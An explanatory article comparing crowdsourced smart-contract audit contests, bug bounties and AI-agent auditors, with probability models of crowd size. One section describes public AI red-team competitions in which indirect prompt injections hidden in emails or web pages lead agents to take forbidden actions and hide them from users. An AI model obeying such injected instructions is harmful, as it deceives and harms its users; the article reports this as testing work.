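# What competitive security audit contests reveal about crowdsourced AI red teaming

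## How audit contests and AI red-team competitions work

An audit contest is a public competition in which many people independently search the same software for security flaws for a limited time and share a prize pool according to what they find. The format developed around cryptocurrency software from 2021 onwards. AI developers and government institutes have since sponsored similar competitions in which members of the public try to make AI models break their rules. The organisers of those competitions have little history to help them decide how many people to attract, what kind of people, and how to pay them. Audit contests have more history, and for hundreds of them anyone can look up which flaws the crowd reported and how many people reported each one.

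### Why a flaw in a smart contract costs money at once

Audit contests examine smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) and hold and move digital assets according to rules in their code. A lending contract, for example, takes deposits, calculates who owes what, and releases funds when its conditions are met, without a person approving the payment. Sherlock, a company that runs audit contests, describes its field as systems "where software directly controls capital", so an ordinary programming mistake can lead to theft. If an outsider can meet the conditions for a withdrawal in a way the programmers did not foresee, they can take other people's deposits in one transaction, and usually nobody can reverse it.

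*On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites industry counts of 149 major security incidents in 2024, with losses of about $1.42 billion, and 135 in 2025, with losses of $3.67 billion. AMBCrypto, a news site, put losses for April 2026 alone above $600 million. These totals include hacks that a code review could not have prevented, such as thefts using stolen keys. Still, losses on this scale explain why projects pay outsiders to review their code before launch.

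### From frozen code to payout

Audit contests run in much the same way on every platform. The sponsor, the project that wants its code checked, funds the prize pool and fixes the version of the code that reviewers will read. Sherlock asks for that version about 72 hours before the start. CodeHawks, another platform, makes the code public only when the contest opens, so nobody gets a head start. CodeHawks bases the size of the prize pool on the number of lines of code, and Sherlock uses line counts to plan the contest's length, allowing about 3 days for 500 lines, 12 days for 2,000 and 38 days for 6,000. On Code4rena, which introduced the format, reviewers typically had one to three weeks.

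Any registered reviewer (platforms call them wardens, Watsons or hawks) can then start reading the code. Reviewers submit their reports privately, and under Code4rena's rules, anyone who publishes or discusses a flaw before the final report is out can be disqualified from all its events. This rule protects the sponsor. It also keeps reviewers from seeing one another's results, so if twelve people report the same flaw, each has in principle found it independently. The exception is that reviewers may form teams, and each team submits and is paid as one.

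Code4rena normally requires reports of serious flaws in contracts written for Ethereum, the best-known smart contract blockchain, to include a demonstration that the judge can run, though it exempts reviewers with a good track record. Each reviewer submits minor points in a single report. The platforms also exclude some flaws that automated tools can find. CodeHawks runs an automated tool at the start of each contest and pays nothing for the problems it flags. Code4rena began doing the same with V12, an AI auditing tool made by its owner, the security firm Zellic, and typically published the tool's findings within the first two days. Such contests therefore pay only for flaws the tools missed. This probably makes the crowd look less repetitive than it would have on unscreened code, since the easiest flaws are the ones that everybody reports.

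The reports then go to judges, whom Zellic describes as independent auditors who receive a fee and often have hundreds or even thousands of reports to sort. A judge first decides whether the flaw is real, whether it is within the contest's scope, and whether the reviewer has argued the case well enough, then grades its severity. On Code4rena, High means that an attacker could steal, destroy or compromise assets directly, or by an indirect route that does not depend on far-fetched assumptions. Medium means that assets are not directly at risk, but the contract could stop working properly or leak value under conditions that the reviewer has to state. Flaws that put no assets at risk rank below Medium. CodeHawks uses nearly the same definitions. But some platforms add a Critical grade above High, and a Medium on one platform may be a High on another, so severity counts are hard to compare across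 platforms.

The judge also decides which reports describe the same flaw. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, two reports are duplicates if they share a root cause, which in practice means one reasonable fix would stop both. Suppose a contract fails to check who is calling one of its functions. One reviewer shows that an outsider could use this to empty a fund, and another that an outsider could block withdrawals. Adding the check fixes both problems, so the judge counts the reports as one finding with two reporters, and the reviewer who missed the worse consequence may get only partial credit. A flaw that only one person reports is a solo finding.

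A judge who splits one flaw into two can turn a pair of duplicates into two solo findings, which makes the crowd look more varied than it was. Code4rena and CodeHawks both give reviewers 48 hours to comment or appeal after the first round of decisions. Cantina, another platform, also lets reviewers contest a decision but fines them $100 if the objection is invalid.

Participants then receive shares of the sponsor's money based on the severity and uniqueness of their findings, according to Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024). More severe flaws earn more, and a flaw that many people reported earns each of them less. On Cantina, reporting a flaw first doesn't increase the payout. Finally, Code4rena compiles the valid findings into a report and usually releases all the submissions with it, unless the sponsor has asked for privacy. Researchers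 would have very little to study without these records.

### Private audits and bug bounties

Sponsors have two older ways to buy the same service. In a private audit, a project hires a firm, and the firm assigns a small team, often two or three people, who read the code, talk to the developers and check the repairs. A bug bounty is a standing offer, normally on a system that is already live: whoever reports a valid flaw gets a reward, and there is no deadline. Tong, in *Choosing an Audit Competition*, calls the contest a hybrid of the two, with the time limit and fixed price of an audit and the open door of a bounty. (Tong writes for Zellic, which bought Code4rena, and so has a product to sell.)

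Many projects buy more than one kind of security review. In a common sequence that Sherlock describes, a private team reviews the design, a contest is then held on the repaired code, and a bounty opens after launch. A contest on code repaired after a professional review should turn up fewer flaws than one on a first draft, however good the crowd is.

Audit contests are useful for studying crowds because they pay for duplicate reports and therefore record how many people found each flaw. Researchers can use these counts to estimate how likely a single reviewer was to find a given flaw. Private audits and bounty programmes provide less of this information. A private audit normally ends in a joint report, so an outsider cannot tell whether one auditor or the whole team saw a flaw. Bounty programmes commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw, so later discoverers leave little public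 trace.

### The platforms and how to read their numbers

Code4rena, whose closure BlockBeats (2026) reported in May 2026, produced the largest body of results that researchers have used. API Evangelist's *Code4rena*, a third-party profile, lists final totals of about 512 audits, 16,600 registered reviewers and 26,898 findings. Of those findings, 1,607 (about 6%) were rated High, meaning they could directly cost users money. The rounded figures in QuickNode's *Code4rena* agree with these totals.

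These totals count each flaw once. An older version of Code4rena's home page, from when the platform had completed 455 audits, lists 25,152 "unique findings". Submission counts are much higher. For 2023 alone, Code4rena announced 3,005 submissions that judges had rated High, nearly twice the number of separate High findings in the platform's whole history. Confusing the two counts therefore leads to a large overestimate of what a crowd produces. Tong gives the example of a competitor's sales deck that credited a contest with 248 high-severity findings. The contest had a $60,000 prize pool, which usually corresponds to about 3,000 lines of code, so the claim would imply one high-severity flaw in every twelve lines.

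Participant counts need the same care. Tong cites a contest with a $1.2 million prize pool that advertised 573 participants, of whom 58 submitted anything valid. Some platforms count everyone who clicks a button to join. Code4rena claimed an average of more than 100 researchers per audit but did not say how much time each one spent.

The other platforms use slightly different formats. Sherlock assigns a senior reviewer to work alongside the crowd. CodeHawks, which belongs to the security company Cyfrin, also runs practice contests for beginners on code written for the purpose. Immunefi, which took over Code4rena's customers, is mainly a bug bounty platform. By June 2024, it had paid out more than $100 million on over 3,000 reports, according to The Block's *Web3 bug bounty platform Immunefi surpasses $100 million in ethical hacker payouts* (2024).

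Prize pools vary widely. The contests listed on Code4rena's old home page offered between $20,000 and $150,000. Runtime Verification, an audit firm, noted a $1.1 million pool that the blockchain project zkSync offered on Code4rena in 2024. The rules of the *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition*, which covered an upgrade to Ethereum, set a maximum pool of $2 million but reduced it to $50,000 if reviewers found only low-severity flaws.

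### AI red teaming as a competition

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its rules, so that somebody can fix or measure the weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency adopted the idea in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems.

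Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has become too narrow. In their view, a red team should question the whole project, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all, and looking for ways to break the model is only a small part of the job. They have a point, but public competitions focus on breaking the model because strangers can join in and judges can score the results.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run several large AI red-team competitions on a website called the Arena. Its Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the subject of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. The targets were AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to take actions. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in advance and released them in four weekly waves. Each scenario set out an agent, some simulated tools, a forbidden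 behaviour (such as showing a user another patient's medical records) and the criteria for success. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models whose names they could not see.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. It covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no hint of that action.

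Participants chose a scenario and a model, attempted an attack, and saw the agent's response immediately. Each participant saw the models under a different set of random names, which made it hard for the crowd to concentrate their attacks on a model with a reputation for being weak. Attempts carried no penalty, and participants submitted an attack for judging only when they thought it had worked. The competition drew 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. To judge a submission, a program checked whether the agent had actually taken the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the final reply. In the 2025 challenge, participants who disagreed with an automatic verdict could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

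The word "finding" doesn't fit AI red-team competitions well. In an audit contest, a finding is a previously unknown flaw in the code. In an AI competition, the organisers specify the bad behaviour in advance and want to learn whether people can produce it and how much effort that takes. They also don't group successful attacks by root cause. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to that of another attack on the same model and behaviour, so their 8,648 successful attacks may come from far fewer underlying weaknesses. An audit judge would have merged attacks that a single fix could stop, but for a language model it is often unclear what a single fix would be.

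These events are becoming routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan held the indirect prompt injection competition in late 2025 and five more times by August 2026. It also mentions a three-week public bug bounty on agents as companies deploy them. Getting the size and make-up of the crowd about right matters more as organisers repeat these events more often.

### The chance that anybody finds a given flaw

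A short formula connects the size of a crowd to what it can be expected to find. Take one particular flaw, and suppose that each reviewer, working alone, has the same probability p of finding it. Each reviewer then misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers search independently, the probability that every one of them misses it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that at least one of them finds it is whatever remains:

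1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a flaw has p = 5%, so a lone reviewer would miss it 95% of the time. With 14 reviewers, the chance that at least one finds it is 51%. The chance rises to 76% with 28 reviewers and 88% with 42, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Each additional reviewer raises the chance by less than the one before.

The probability p that a reviewer notices a flaw varies from flaw to flaw, even within one contest. One piece of code may contain a mistake that 60% of reviewers would notice and another that only 1% would notice. Four reviewers are nearly always enough to find the first. Finding the second takes 69 reviewers for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. The right crowd size therefore depends on the difficulty of the flaw, so no single size suits a whole contest.

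Estimating p from a real contest is hard because somebody has to decide who counts as a reviewer. Suppose six people reported a certain flaw in the contest that advertised 573 participants. The detection probability is about 1% if all 573 count, and about 10% if only the 58 with valid findings do. Neither figure is right, because the 573 include people who signed up but never opened the code, and the 58 exclude people who read it carefully and found nothing.

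The formula also rests on two assumptions, and real crowds violate both. One is that reviewers find flaws independently. Suppose spotting a flaw takes specialist knowledge, and there is an even chance nobody in the crowd has it. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding the flaw when the crowd has the knowledge and no chance otherwise, the average is still 5%. But 59 reviewers now find the flaw just under half the time, rather than the 95% the formula predicts, and adding more reviewers with the same background cannot raise the figure above 50%. Reviewers who took the same courses or rely on the same tools may be in roughly this position.

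The other assumption is that reviewers are equally skilled. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of their competition. Unequal skill makes a crowd more likely to find a flaw if the average chance per reviewer stays the same. Twenty reviewers with a 5% chance each will find the flaw 64% of the time. If two of them have a 50% chance and the other eighteen have none, the average is still 5%, but the crowd finds the flaw 75% of the time. However, the result then depends on two people. If both are busy that week, the sponsor sees only that eighteen reviewers found nothing serious, and can't tell that the two who could have found the flaw were missing.

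That leaves the sponsor of an audit contest or AI competition with three questions. How large does the crowd have to be before another reviewer is no longer worth the money? Which differences between reviewers lead them to find different flaws? And how should the prize pool work to encourage people to look for a flaw that only one reviewer in a hundred would see, when the flaw everybody sees is much easier to report?

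## The cases for a large crowd and for a few chosen experts

The software developer Eric Raymond made the case for large crowds before audit contests existed. Writing about Linux, a free operating system that volunteers have built over the internet since 1991, he said that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The audit firm Runtime Verification has argued against large crowds on the grounds that most participants in a contest may be beginners. Many of the people who publicly argue for either side sell contests, audits by chosen experts, or both.

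### Many eyeballs

Raymond's essay *Release Early, Release Often* also states the claim at greater length, saying that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. He argues that testers look at the program in slightly different ways and with different tools, so each extra tester raises the chance that a hard bug is easy for at least one of them. Most people might have almost no chance of finding a given flaw, while a few have a high chance. A sponsor who can't tell who those few are has a good reason to invite everybody.

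Raymond also thought a crowd was easy to manage, since debuggers have to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to one another. Duplicated work was rarely a problem either. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, sometimes released more than one new version in a day, so a fix reached everyone before many people had wasted time on the same bug. But in an audit contest, the code stays frozen and the reports stay private, so fifty people can each spend a day writing up the same mistake.

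Contests with a prize pool and open sign-up also filter participants much less than Linux did. Linux contributors had used the software, learned how it worked and produced a plausible fix, and Raymond thought anyone who got that far was very likely to have something useful to offer.

Raymond's main evidence for a large crowd was that undiscovered bugs had not caused Linux to collapse. This is weak support, because Linux also had a very good engineer in charge. Bug bounties later provided quantitative data.

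### What 35 bug bounty programmes showed

For *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2018), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected the sizes and dates of the rewards that 35 public programmes had paid through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform that opened in December 2013. Another 45 public programmes didn't publish enough detail about their rewards, and HackerOne didn't disclose how many private programmes it ran.

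The study tested a theory that Brady, Anderson and Ball proposed in a 1999 technical report. They argued that each tester exercises software in a way that reflects their skills and habits of thought, and so exposes bugs that other testers would miss. If they were right, a researcher should do well in a programme at first and then stop finding bugs, while a newcomer with a different background should still find some.

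Maillart and colleagues modelled one researcher working through one programme. In the simplest version, the chance of finding yet another bug shrinks by a constant factor each time:

P(k+1) = β × P(k), where β is less than 1

If β is 0.5, for example, the chance halves with every bug the researcher finds. Rewards move the other way, because the bugs that remain are harder and programmes tend to pay more for them. If R(k) is the researcher's total reward after k bugs, the expected payoff is

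U(k) = P(k) × R(k)

and carrying on makes sense only if the reward grows fast enough to make up for the falling chance. The paper compares this to the St Petersburg lottery, a coin-tossing game in which the pot doubles with every head. Its average winnings are in theory unlimited, yet few people will pay much to play. A bug hunter is in a somewhat different position, since every further search costs time and the hunter can quit whenever they like. The model treats quitting as a fall in P(k) to zero.

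Maillart and colleagues fitted power-law curves to the data, so doubling k has the same proportional effect whether k is 2 or 20. They fitted one set of curves for a researcher's work within a single programme and another for a researcher's work across all the programmes.

| | Chance of a k-th bug | Total reward | Expected payoff | Change in payoff when k doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one programme | k^−1.85 | k^1.40 | k^−0.45 | down 27% |
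| Across all programmes | k^−1.05 | k^1.24 | k^0.19 | up 14% |

Within one programme, a researcher is only about 28% as likely to find a tenth bug as a fifth. The total reward is 2.6 times as large by the tenth bug, but the expected payoff still falls. Researchers who move between programmes can keep their expected payoff rising, though slowly.

Across the programmes, the number of bugs grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers enrolled, so twice as many researchers went with 2.14 times as many bugs. Individual results were very uneven. The share of researchers with more than x bugs in a programme fell roughly as 1/x^1.63, so only about a third as many people passed 20 bugs as passed 10. Even so, Maillart and colleagues concluded that no single researcher could find most of the bugs in a programme, and that a programme's success depended mainly on how many people it enrolled.

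They therefore advised programmes to spend their effort on recruiting people who have never worked on them before, rather than on keeping those who have already done well. They criticised Uber, which had designed its 2016 bounty partly to find security experts to hire. In their view, Uber was treating researchers as substitutes for one another, when the data showed them to be complements.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The study worked from records of rewards, so its count of enrolled researchers presumably includes only people who had earned at least one and omits those who searched and found nothing. In such a count, more researchers almost necessarily means more bugs, because each researcher adds at least one. A sponsor deciding whether to invite another hundred strangers needs to know how many of them will find anything, which the exponent of 1.10 doesn't show.

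The figure also comes from comparing different programmes. A famous company with a lot of software probably attracts more researchers and has more bugs, so the two numbers would rise together even if the extra researchers added little.

The falling chance of finding another bug also has two possible explanations. Researchers may have run out of ideas, or they may have grown bored and left for a programme where bugs were easier to find. Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how long anyone spent searching. It is reasonable to infer from the figures that new people find bugs that earlier ones no longer can, but they did not observe this directly.

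### Competition for the same researchers

Maillart and colleagues also found that programmes compete for attention. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined as 1/t^0.4, which means the rate fell to about 40% of its earlier level with each tenfold increase in time since launch. Each additional programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Higher rewards at the new programmes also seemed to draw reports away, but this effect was statistically detectable in only one version of the analysis, and only weakly. Older programmes lost less than younger ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

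Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, objected that causation might run the other way, since companies could be launching programmes because existing ones were getting a lot of reports. To get around this, they used the number of publicly reported data breaches over the previous nine months to predict how many programmes would launch. News of breaches should push companies to sign up without otherwise changing how many bugs researchers report. In HackerOne's own data from August 2014 to January 2020, which included private programmes and more than 50,000 valid reports, the estimated effect of new programmes was still negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

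Ng worked at HackerOne, which would like to tell existing customers that new programmes don't reduce the number of reports they receive. An earlier Stanford version of the study, written by Sridhar alone and also called *Hacking for Good*, had found that new programmes did reduce reports to existing ones. The answer evidently depends on the method, and an uncertain estimate is not evidence of no effect. Sridhar and Ng also warned that platforms might run out of researchers if they grew large enough.

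### The code that a private team leaves until last

Audit platforms have a more practical argument for crowds, based on how private teams spend their time. Tong explains in *Why We Acquired Code4rena* that Zellic's private audits last for a fixed period, so the auditors concentrate on catastrophes such as an attacker stealing all the funds or halting a blockchain. Less critical parts of the code and minor flaws sometimes have to wait, which Tong calls a "consistent pain point". Contests also have deadlines, but a hundred people can review much more code in the available time than two or three can, including the auxiliary contracts and connections to other systems that the private team hardly touched.

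Tong argues that crowds in these contests find deep flaws, not only minor ones, and that "dark horses" (previously unknown reviewers) regularly outperform established names. Tong gives no figures for how often this happens, and the article is also a sales pitch for a package that combines a private audit with a contest.

*Audit Competitions*, an Immunefi sales page, gives an average of 6.2 critical or high-severity findings per contest, compared with 1.5 per audit by a top-tier firm. It gives the cost of a serious finding as $6,548 in a contest and roughly $66,000 in a private audit.

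These numbers are easy to misread. The median contest found only two serious flaws and 29% of contests found none, so a few very productive contests must be pulling up the average. The private audit cost is an assumed $100,000 per report, while the contest cost leaves out Immunefi's own fee. Immunefi also doesn't say whether the contests and audits covered code of similar size or quality.

### Ten contests at once

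In *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*, published on Runtime Verification's website, Len (2024) argues against relying on crowds. In August 2024, the five main platforms were running ten contests between them. A reviewer known as xuwinnie had recently won more than $500,000 of zkSync's $1.1 million prize pool. Len argues that neither xuwinnie nor anyone else at that level could give all ten contests serious attention. The best reviewers will probably go where the prizes are largest, so a smaller project might attract many participants and still get only junior reviewers.

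They would also be short of time, whereas attackers have no deadline after the launch. Len reports that the last four contests averaged 5,342 lines of code and ran for two or three weeks each. Sherlock's planning guide now allows about 32 days for 5,000 lines.

Len also doubts that a crowd reads the code evenly. A minor flaw that many people report can pay each of them less than a dollar. Reviewers therefore have a reason to look for the kind of severe flaw they specialise in and then move on to the next contest, so parts of the code that seem unlikely to contain one may get little or no attention. Tong expects the crowd to read the parts that private auditors skip, but Len expects the crowd to skip them too.

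Even a productive crowd takes up the developers' time. The lead developer of a well-known project told Len that they spent most of their working hours in the first two weeks of a Code4rena contest answering reviewers' questions. Len recommends spending at most half of the initial security budget on contest prizes, and a smaller share for larger projects. An audit firm should review the design before the contest and check the fixes afterwards.

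Runtime Verification is the kind of firm that would be hired for this. Len also has no attendance records showing that any of the ten contests had a weak field, and writes only that some "may" have had one. Still, Maillart and colleagues, whose paper is otherwise the best support for large crowds, found that new programmes draw researchers away from existing ones, which makes Len's worry more plausible. If contests share a limited supply of good reviewers, each new contest weakens the others a little, and a sponsor who looks only at the headcount won't notice.

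Some platforms advertise exclusive access to leading reviewers instead of a large crowd. According to Tong, these exclusivity deals often only pay reviewers to stay off rival platforms, without requiring them to enter any particular contest or spend a set number of hours on it.

### Paid leads and invited reviewers

The platforms responded to such worries by guaranteeing that some strong reviewers would take part. Sherlock (2022) announced a format that combined a private audit with an open contest. One reviewer or team received guaranteed pay, as an auditor at a firm would, and everyone else competed for a prize pool. Sherlock complained that ordinary contests did not guarantee talented reviewers or a minimum amount of work, and left developers with hundreds of reports to sort through. It also said it was "officially rejecting" private audits by two or three people.

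Sherlock sold up to $10 million of cover against hacks on the code it reviewed, so a missed flaw could lead to a claim. This unusual stake gave it a reason to choose a format that worked. But it was also selling the format, and although it wrote in its announcement that "the data doesn't lie", it gave no data there comparing contests with private audits.

Sherlock's *Security Expert Guide* (2022) originally let reviewers in the top 10% of the leaderboard apply to lead a contest for $10,000 a week. Later rules, in Sherlock's *Lead Senior Watson Selection Process*, required at least 28 days of contest experience and a quarter of the average points held by the top five senior reviewers. Sherlock gave the job to the highest-ranked senior reviewer who volunteered within 72 hours. The lead earned $7,500, $10,000 or $12,500 a week, depending on whether they ranked in the bottom, middle or top third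 of senior reviewers. The lead also checked the fixes and helped with the judging. Candidates who were not chosen could still compete for the prize pool.

If a paid lead has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, the sponsor has at least that chance even if nobody else competent takes part. But one person can't remove the variance that comes from depending on "who shows up", as Sherlock has claimed its model does. The lead in this example misses the flaw 40% of the time, and the sponsor then depends on the other contestants as much as in any other contest. Sherlock also chose leads by rank and availability, so a lead may not have known the type of code under review.

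Other formats use a few selected reviewers instead of a crowd. Code4rena's Invitational audits had three to eight places, which went to the highest-ranked people who replied within 48 hours. If the sponsor had already held an open contest, some of the places went to the people who had done best in it. Code4rena agreed "absolutely" that its purpose was to get as many eyes as possible on the code, but defended the smaller audits as a way to save money, because some projects couldn't afford a large crowd.

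Saving money can't be the only reason to hold invitation-only contests, though. Cantina's *Opportunities* lists one with a $2.01 million prize pool, nearly as large as the $2.35 million pool for its open contest on Uniswap v4, a new version of a cryptocurrency exchange. Cyfrin's *Competitive Audits* recommends private contests to customers who want to keep their code confidential and choose their own reviewers, and open contests to those who want the widest range of expertise and a lower cost per flaw found.

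Immunefi selects for fit as well as rank, and promises in *Introducing Invite-Only Programs* to match reviewers to each project by skills, experience and knowledge of the technology. Immunefi's *IOP* gives the results of an invitation-only contest for a project called Hinkal in April and May 2024. Reviewers received a guaranteed fee plus a reward for each valid flaw. The top earner made $4,000 and had one high-severity finding, while the next three received $2,500 each and had no valid findings. There may have been little to find, but if the reviewers Immunefi had picked for their expertise missed any flaws, nobody outside the group had the chance to find them.

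Immunefi advertises two hundred reviewers per contest, but it also sells the services of a select few. The Block reported that an invitation-only group called the All Stars carries out the company's private audits.

Sherlock changed course again in August 2026, when it launched Audit Engine, which combines AI systems with selected human reviewers. It said that contests would continue alongside Audit Engine, but by October the index of its documentation listed the contest rules, including those for paid leads, under the heading "deprecated, replaced by Audit Engine".

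### Can anyone pick the right reviewers beforehand?

Hiring a small team instead of a crowd requires knowing whom to choose. Consensys Diligence imagines a contest in which ten of the hundred participants would together have found every flaw. The sponsor could have paid only those ten, but nobody knows who they are until the contest is over.

Platforms use rankings as a substitute, and skill is certainly uneven. Sridhar and Ng cite an estimate that the top 7% of hackers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. But the estimate uses the same reports to identify the top 7% and to measure their share. The case for a small invited team requires the stronger claim that the people at the top of last year's ranking will find this year's flaws.

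If a person's chance of finding another bug falls with each one they find in the same software, the reviewers with the best record on a project may have the least left to find there. For this reason, Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to recruit newcomers. Code4rena did the opposite when it reserved invitations for the top performers in a sponsor's previous contest. The better policy probably depends on how much the code has changed. Knowing the old version helps a reviewer with a rewrite, but they are unlikely to have many new ideas about code they have already read several times.

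Code4rena and Sherlock could rank reviewers only because those reviewers had entered earlier contests, and a newcomer has no rank. This matters if some of the best people are newcomers, as Tong says of the dark horses. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) similarly reports that Google's higher bug bounties from July 2024 attracted a small number of very productive new researchers. If every sponsor switched to invitations, the platforms would gradually lose their way of finding out whom to invite.

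### Does everyone else add anything serious?

Suppose a sponsor manages to identify the five best reviewers, and each has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw. If they work independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them finds it. Adding 95 ordinary reviewers with a 1% chance each raises that to 93.5%, which cuts the risk of missing the flaw by more than half, but if the 95 have no chance, it stays at 83%. The case for inviting them therefore depends on whether their chance is 1% or zero, which would be hard to tell from watching any one of them work.

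Bug bounties allow a rough comparison between open and invited crowds. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes on HackerOne engage about 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones, which require an invitation. In one version of their analysis, public programmes received only about one more valid report a month than private ones, while the median programme received four. The estimate is imprecise, though, and every programme in their sample had started out private, so the invited researchers had probably found the easy bugs before the public arrived. Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of severity, and the value of an extra report a month depends on whether it is critical or trivial.

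A larger crowd also has drawbacks. Public programmes receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports as private ones, and someone has to read them. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Management Science*, shows that more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company offering it. The paper models a single vulnerability and hackers who may exploit it instead of reporting it. The hackers differ in how much they could gain from an attack but not in what they can see, so the model leaves out Raymond's reason for wanting more of them.

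Tong and Len could both be right about different contests. A large prize pool might attract enough good reviewers to cover even the dull parts of the code, while a small pool in a busy month attracts beginners who all report the same few mistakes. Finding out would require knowing who reported each serious flaw, how highly that person ranked before the contest, and whether any of the leading reviewers also reported it.

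## The case for replacing most of the crowd with AI agents

A sponsor can now also run an AI agent on the code and do without most of the people. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) opens by quoting Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security firm OpenZeppelin, who said in May 2026 that "coding agents are superhuman at finding vulnerabilities". Aráoz added that defenders have to fix every bug, while an attacker needs only one. Relying on an agent alone is therefore risky, because it could find more flaws than anyone in a crowd and still miss the one that an attacker uses.

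### Why Code4rena closed

Code4rena announced its closure in the same month, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected. In a statement quoted by AMBCrypto, Immunefi gave no reason for the closure and said only that it was taking on the bounty customers following Code4rena's "decision to wind down operations". According to API Evangelist, Code4rena said it would complete its active contests and bounties. bitbank's *Web3監査大手Code4rena、サービス終了発表* dates the end of the service to late in the second quarter of 2026.

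None of these accounts gives Code4rena's own reason for closing. AMBCrypto asks why the platform closed, then turns to the year's hacks without answering. 36Crypto's *Code4rena Shuts Down as DeFi Security Failures Keep Investors Away* (2026) reports the closure alongside falling confidence in DeFi, the financial services that run on smart contracts. Lower confidence may be part of the explanation, but more hacks could just as easily have brought an audit platform more customers.

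The platform's finances suggest another possibility, since contests probably earned Code4rena little with or without competition from AI. *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* reports that Zellic bought Code4rena in 2024. Zellic later promised to run contests without a platform fee "indefinitely". In the standard arrangement, sponsors paid a judging fee and got back 96% of the prize pool if nobody found a High or Medium flaw.

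But Zellic was also selling an AI alternative. In its October 2025 newsletter, Zellic wrote that some audit providers already did worse than the leading language models, and that it wanted its V12 tool to be "at least as good as the worst auditing firms". Roughly 70% of the bugs in its records of more than 1,000 audits were coding mistakes, which it thought AI was good at finding. It thought AI was bad at finding errors in a project's design or business logic, and said the best humans still far outperformed the best AI systems. AI may have contributed to Code4rena's closure, but no public evidence establishes that it did.

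### Third place among 896 reviewers

Contests still drew crowds after Code4rena closed. In one that ended in November 2026, 896 reviewers submitted reports and shared a $50,000 prize pool. In *Shuttle*, Xue, Gu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the audit firm CertiK, describe entering an AI auditing system called LucidScan in that contest.

LucidScan first reads the project's documentation, works out what each function is supposed to do, and groups functions that change the same records to examine them together. Four parallel processes then flag possible flaws, for example in how the code handles an amount of zero. Finally, the system merges duplicates and checks each possible flaw by putting actual numbers through the code.

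A second program, Shuttle, developed this procedure over eight rounds. It traced flaws that LucidScan had missed to the step where each was lost, then proposed changes to the steps that failed most often. The language model stayed the same throughout. On 13 projects not used in this development, the average share of Critical, High and Medium flaws that LucidScan found rose from 29% to 70%.

In the live contest, LucidScan did best on the most serious flaws:

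| Severity | Findings in the contest | Found by LucidScan | Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 6 | 75% | joint 1st |
| Medium | 64 | 28 | 44% | joint 2nd |
| Low | 151 | 24 | 16% | 3rd |
| Informational | 229 | 16 | 7% | joint 6th |

The agent came third overall and won $1,136. The judges accepted 78 of its 84 reports, which included more than the mistakes that everybody finds. It reported a high-severity flaw in a pool that automatically rebalanced its holdings, which only 13 of the 896 participants reported. If each reviewer had a 13 in 896 chance of spotting that flaw, a contest with 50 reviewers would miss it nearly half the time.

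Before submitting the agent's reports, Xue and colleagues filtered them against the contest rules, removed duplicates and verified that the flaws were real. They treat this work as separate from the system they were testing, and the $4.92 they give as the cost of running LucidScan on a typical project doesn't include it. They also withhold the names of the contest and the platform, so outsiders can't check the ranking.

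zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* states that nearly every auditor now uses AI to understand code, look for flaws and prepare demonstrations, so many of the 895 people LucidScan competed against were presumably running agents of their own. That makes LucidScan's rank more impressive, but it also means that AI probably helped with some of the findings LucidScan missed.

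### An agent with a checklist

An earlier agent did much worse on serious flaws. In *SPECA*, Kamba and Sannai (2026) entered their agent in the Ethereum Fusaka contest, which covered 11 separately written programs that run the Ethereum network and must all follow the same specification. SPECA turned the specification into a checklist. When one program failed an item, the agent looked for the same mistake in the others, which produced 13 of its 17 valid findings.

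The contest received 366 submissions, of which 101 were valid. SPECA made 54 of the submissions, and 17 of those were valid, a success rate of 31% compared with 27% for everyone else. Kamba and Sannai say a specialist needed about 40 minutes per submission, 10 to check the finding and 30 to write it up with a working demonstration. By these measures, the agent did slightly better than the average contestant and needed little human time. But none of its valid findings was rated High or Medium severity, and it missed seven flaws that were. Four depended on details or unstated assumptions in the specification, two on timing, and one on an outside software library.

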